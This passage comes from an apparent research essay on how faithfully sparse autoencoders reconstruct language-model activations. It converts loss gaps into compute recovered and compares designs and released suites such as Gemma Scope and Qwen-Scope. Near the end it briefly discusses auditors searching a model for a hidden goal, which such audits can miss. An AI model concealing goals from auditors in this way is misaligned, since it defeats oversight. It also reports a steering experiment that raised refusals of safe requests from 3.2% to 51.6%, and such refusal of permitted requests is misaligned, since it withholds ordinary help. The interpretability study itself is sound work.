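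For comparison, the part of the GPT-4 formula that depends on dictionary size falls by 31% for each tenfold increase when k = 32. An error that falls by only 4.5% would be hard to distinguish from a floor over the range of sizes tested. High-dimensional manifolds could therefore produce a curve like the one Gao and colleagues found, but the fit alone cannot establish that they do. Independent noise in every dimension would produce a similar curve, but it would leave nothing for an autoencoder to explain, whereas a manifold may carry information that the model uses.

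Changing the activation function or the sparsity penalty would not remove this problem, because gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders all build their reconstructions from single directions. A design could instead give each feature a small subspace, so that one active unit covers a whole circle. Its complexity would then include the extra numbers inside each unit, so L0 would no longer be a fair measure of sparsity. Some features may not fit even this design. Engels and colleagues cite work on small recurrent networks that stored sequences in onion-like layers, where what a vector represents depends on its size as well as its direction, so no linear subspace contains the feature.

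## How much of the compute gap the new designs close

Papers on new designs report cuts in the loss gap, usually on small models, but the only measurement of compute recovered is the 10% for GPT-4. We can calculate how far a given cut would raise that 10% if it carried over to GPT-4.

### From a smaller loss gap to more compute

Write R for the distance between the original loss and the irreducible loss, and g for the loss gap. The earlier conversion formula then becomes

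compute recovered = (1 + g/R)^(−1/a)

Taking logarithms gives

ln(compute recovered) = −(1/a) × ln(1 + g/R)

When g is small beside R, ln(1 + g/R) is close to g/R, so the logarithm of compute recovered is roughly proportional to the loss gap. Suppose a better autoencoder leaves a share s of the gap. The logarithm then shrinks to about s times its old value, which is the same as raising compute recovered to the power s. From a start of 10%, the result is about 0.1^s:

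| Cut in the loss gap | s | 0.1^s | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 32% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 79% | 76% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 89% | 87% |

By this rule, reaching 50% requires cutting the gap by about 70%, and reaching Greenblatt's target of 90% requires cutting it by about 95%. The full formula gives 74% and 96%. The rule is always a little optimistic, because halving the gap reduces the logarithm by less than half. The rule is less accurate when the gap is large. From a start of 1%, halving the gap gives 10% by the rule but only 7% by the full formula.

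The full formula doesn't require GPT-4's loss here. A compute recovered of 10% fixes g/R at 0.42, whatever the original and irreducible losses are, so only the exponent a is uncertain. With the value of a from Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit, halving the gap gives a compute recovered of 28% instead of 29%. The weak point is the assumption that GPT-4 would respond like the much smaller models on which researchers measured the cuts.

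### The designs side by side

The table collects the main results from the earlier sections. An arrow runs from the comparison design to the new one.

| Design | Compared with | Model, layer and latents | L0 at equal loss gap | Loss gap at similar L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ReLU | Gemma-7B, layer 20, 131,072 (ReLU: 196,608) | 27.8 → 12.3 (−56%) | 0.486 → 0.251 (−48%) |
| TopK | ReLU | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | No figure | 0.404 → 0.125 (−69%), but L0 rises from 122 to 160 |
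| JumpReLU | ReLU | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | No figure | 0.404 → 0.116 (−71%), but L0 rises from 122 to 155 |
| JumpReLU | TopK | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | No figure | 0.125 → 0.116 (−7%) |
| BatchTopK | TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8, 3,072 to 24,576 | No figure | Smaller at most sizes, shown only as curves |
| End-to-end, KL only | ReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 6, 46,080 | 69.4 → 27.5 (−60%) | 0.228 → 0.099 (−57%) |
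| End-to-end, downstream | ReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 6, 46,080 | 69.4 → 36.8 (−47%) | 0.228 → 0.124 (−46%) |
| Short fine-tuning | The same design without it | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000; Pythia-160M, 16,000 | No figure | −20% to −50% |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 65,536 | No figure | Similar, slightly larger at low L0 |
| Crosscoder | One autoencoder per layer | Four models, eight places each, 16,384 | No figure | No figure; 43–76% more variance unexplained |

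Apart from fine-tuning, every large cut is relative to the ReLU autoencoder. The differences from TopK or BatchTopK are small, and Matryoshka does slightly worse. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 already used TopK, so its 10% figure includes most of the gain from the new activation functions.

That first step may have made a large difference. On Pythia-160M, the ReLU autoencoder's loss gap was 3.2 times TopK's. If the same ratio held on GPT-4, a ReLU autoencoder would have recovered about 0.4% of the compute. This comparison probably overstates TopK's contribution, because the TopK autoencoder on Pythia also had more active latents.

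Converting a particular result into compute requires the original loss, which few papers give. For the gated comparison on Gemma-7B, it follows from the published scores. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 gives a loss of 19.6, and the loss gaps of 0.486 and 0.251 correspond to 97.2% and 98.5% loss recovered. After rounding, only an original loss between about 2.3 and 2.55 fits both. The Chinchilla constants then give these ranges:

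| Autoencoder on Gemma-7B, layer 20 | L0 | Loss gap | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27.8 | 0.486 | 2–5% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.251 | 10–19% |
| Gated | 123 | 0.071 | 48–60% |

The ranges account only for rounding, and other errors are probably larger. The test text differed from Gemma's training data, which probably raised the original loss and so made the autoencoders look better. Gemma-7B may also be far from the Chinchilla curve.

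Comparing the table's rows is still informative. Gating raised the share of compute recovered by around ten percentage points, and allowing four times as many active latents raised it by about forty more. Bushnaq had said he would be surprised if anyone had reached 50% on a good model. The last row may be a counterexample, but the conversion is too rough to confirm this.

The share of compute recovered depends heavily on the strength of the language model. If GPT-2 small's original loss is about 3.3, as it was for the early autoencoders for that model, KL training at layer 6 would raise compute recovered from 42% to 68%, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

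### What current methods might do for GPT-4

Karvonen's short fine-tuning is the most promising addition to a TopK autoencoder. It takes only 0.5–10% of a typical training budget and cuts the loss gap by 20–50%. A cut of that size would raise the GPT-4 autoencoder from the equivalent of 10% of pretraining compute to 15–29%. Adapting the language model instead cuts the loss gap by 30–55%, which would raise the figure to 18–32%. The two methods mostly correct the same error, so their gains would not fully add up.

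Switching to JumpReLU would add little, since *Jumping Ahead* found it at best slightly better than TopK. If the 7% advantage on Pythia held for GPT-4 and could be combined with the best fine-tuning result, the compute recovered would reach 31%.

A larger dictionary would help too, but the error floor limits the gain. With 32 of 16.8 million latents active, about two-thirds of the reconstruction error would remain however large the dictionary became. If the loss gap fell in proportion to the error, an unlimited dictionary would raise compute recovered from 10% to about 20%. If fine-tuning also cut the loss gap by 50%, and the two gains were independent, compute recovered would rise to 42%. Recovering more would require a higher L0 or a method that corrects a different part of the error.

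All these figures are illustrative. Gao and colleagues published a measured value of compute recovered in 2024, and nobody seems to have published another since, although any company that trains a family of models of different sizes could measure one.

### Loss gaps in the released suites

Several groups have released large sets of trained autoencoders so that other researchers don't need to train their own:

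| Suite | Language models | Design | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
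| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 65,000 |

Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma Scope, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0. This took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They plot the loss gaps only as curves and don't give the original losses, so the gaps can't be converted into compute.

The curves still show that autoencoders on the residual stream raise the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, although all three leave similar shares of variance unexplained. Among the kinds of text tested, the loss gap was smallest for formulaic mathematics problems and largest for Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the Europarl gap is large because the training text was mostly English. An average loss gap on English text may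 therefore understate the gap in other languages.

They also inserted autoencoders trained on the base model into the chat model. On the chat model's own responses, these raised the loss almost as little as autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. On users' prompts, they sometimes lowered the loss, probably because chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write. When the loss falls, compute recovered would exceed 100%, which makes no sense as a measure of what the autoencoder preserved. Next-token loss is a poor measure of what training achieved in chat models, and researchers would need a test closer to what those models are trained to do.

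*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) measured both the loss gap and explained variance, but its explained variance isn't comparable with Gemma Scope's. Llama Scope divides the squared error by the activation's squared length instead of its squared distance from the mean. An autoencoder that outputs only the mean scores zero on the usual measure, but scores well on Llama Scope's if the mean is large.

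Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) plots loss gaps for the 1-billion-parameter model, again without the original loss. The same pattern holds, with the largest gaps in the residual stream.

The suite combines several ideas from the earlier sections. Besides the Matryoshka loss, it has a strong penalty on very frequent latents, which removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. In earlier tests, both changes slightly reduced fidelity. The builders seem to have accepted that in return for cleaner latents. They fine-tuned only a few of the autoencoders on the model's output, with the loss

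(‖x − x̂‖² + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

As in Karvonen's version, α puts the two terms on the same scale. The new setting β controls the weight of the KL term, and β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how its autoencoders were trained but doesn't report a loss gap. The autoencoders use k = 50 or 100, and nearly all have a negligible number of dead latents. The team dropped activation vectors of extreme length from the training data, which should limit the distortion from massive activations.

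*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from another Alibaba group, introduces the Qwen3-Instruct suite. It also reports loss results only as plots. On Qwen3-1.7B, the autoencoders preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers, do much worse in layers 2 to 4, then gradually improve. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions, so the conclusion again depends on the fidelity measure.

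In this suite, autoencoders on attention outputs preserve performance worst, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. The paper suggests that attention outputs depend more on context and are harder to recover. The measure may be part of the reason. The paper calls it "delta LM loss" but describes it as how much of the original performance is restored. If it is normalised like loss recovered, scores from different places in the model aren't comparable. Some of the autoencoders may also have trained poorly, since at equal L0 the attention autoencoders with 65,000 latents were less stable than those with 16,000.

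### What fidelity costs in size

A Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has two matrices of 131,072 by 3,584, which together contain 0.94 billion parameters. The language model has about 9 billion parameters in 42 layers, so each layer has at most 0.22 billion. The autoencoder is therefore more than four times as large as a layer, and one with a million latents would be nearly as large as the whole model.

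Parameter count is a harsh test, because nobody reads the matrices directly. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, allows a fairer comparison. To describe one activation, one has to specify which k of the n latents are active and how strongly. With 8 bits for each value, that takes

log₂(n choose k) + 8k bits

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 autoencoders supplies the matching errors:

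| Latents | Active latents | Normalised error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.42 | 680 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.34 | 2,480 |
| 131,072 | 270 | 0.30 | 4,950 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.30 | 910 |

The last two rows have the same error. Describing each token takes less than a fifth as many bits with the larger dictionary, but the dictionary itself also takes bits to describe. If each direction has 3,584 entries of 8 bits, as it might for Gemma 2 9B, the extra directions take about 480 billion bits. The larger dictionary saves roughly 4,000 bits per token, so it makes up for those extra bits after 120 million tokens. Gemma Scope's autoencoders trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, so by this measure the savings from a bigger dictionary far outweigh its extra size.

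The trade-off is different for a person, because the larger dictionary needs 128 times as many labels. Even at the smaller size, ten-word labels for dictionaries at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would total 55 million words, roughly the length of 550 novels. Using a larger dictionary to improve fidelity keeps the description of each token short but makes the full set of labels harder to learn.

Better training can shorten the description without enlarging the dictionary. By the formula above, the drop in L0 from KL training on GPT-2 reduces the description from about 1,300 bits per token to 560. The shorter description is an improvement only if the latents are meaningful, but the KL-trained latents varied between random seeds.

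One reply to Bushnaq's complaint about reconstruction scores proposed explainability as the second axis, alongside compute recovered. Researchers would have to give necessary and sufficient conditions for each latent to activate. This is stricter than L0, the count of active latents, because a sparse code whose latents nobody can describe would score badly. It is also much harder to measure.

### Whether the gap matters

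Inserting the reconstruction into the model is a way of testing an autoencoder, and many applications never do it. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of one latent's direction d to the activation x:

x + αd

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in x, so the loss gap doesn't harm the steered model. The success of steering depends mainly on whether that one direction is right.

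In the Qwen3-Instruct paper, for example, researchers looked for a latent linked to refusing requests and added its direction at one layer to try to make the model refuse everything. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the share of unsafe requests that Qwen3-4B refused rose from 68.5% to 95%, and the share of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. Adding a random latent's direction instead cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3%, so the choice of latent mattered. But the paper doesn't report results for a simpler direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which the team had already computed to choose the layer. The experiment shows that an imperfect autoencoder can supply a useful direction, but not that an autoencoder is needed to find it.

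*Qwen-Scope* describes a similar repair, in which suppressing a Chinese-language latent stopped Qwen3 from switching to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team also uses the set of latents that a benchmark activates to represent the abilities it tests. This use is more vulnerable to the gap, because two benchmarks could differ in abilities for which the dictionary has no latents.

Neel Nanda agreed with Bushnaq that the loss in effective compute is real, easy to overlook and bad, but guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. He would rather judge them by how much they help with actual tasks.

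By that standard, the results have been mixed. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Simple linear classifiers trained on the model's own activations had detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder latents had. The team was judging usefulness against simpler methods, so a smaller loss gap alone would not have reversed its decision.

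Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, which suggests it saw a use for autoencoders as tools. McDougall and colleagues say they are interested in tracing computations across layers and debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". The company hopes outside researchers will use the suite to audit AI agents and work on jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy.

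A fuller explanation matters most when the aim is to rule something out. An auditor checking a model for a hidden goal may find a latent for that goal, if one exists and is active, even with an autoencoder that recovers 10% of the compute. But if the auditor finds nothing, the goal could still lie in the part that the autoencoder misses. Raising compute recovered to 30% would make a negative result more reassuring, but the autoencoder would still miss most of the effect of training.

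The gap also matters when researchers trace a model's computation, especially if they replace many layers at once. Karvonen argues that smaller error terms in the resulting diagrams reduce the risk of overlooking an important signal, and he considers this the most likely benefit of his fine-tuning.

Researchers have largely not measured how much a given loss gap matters for such work. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. McDougall and colleagues listed the same question almost word for word a year later.
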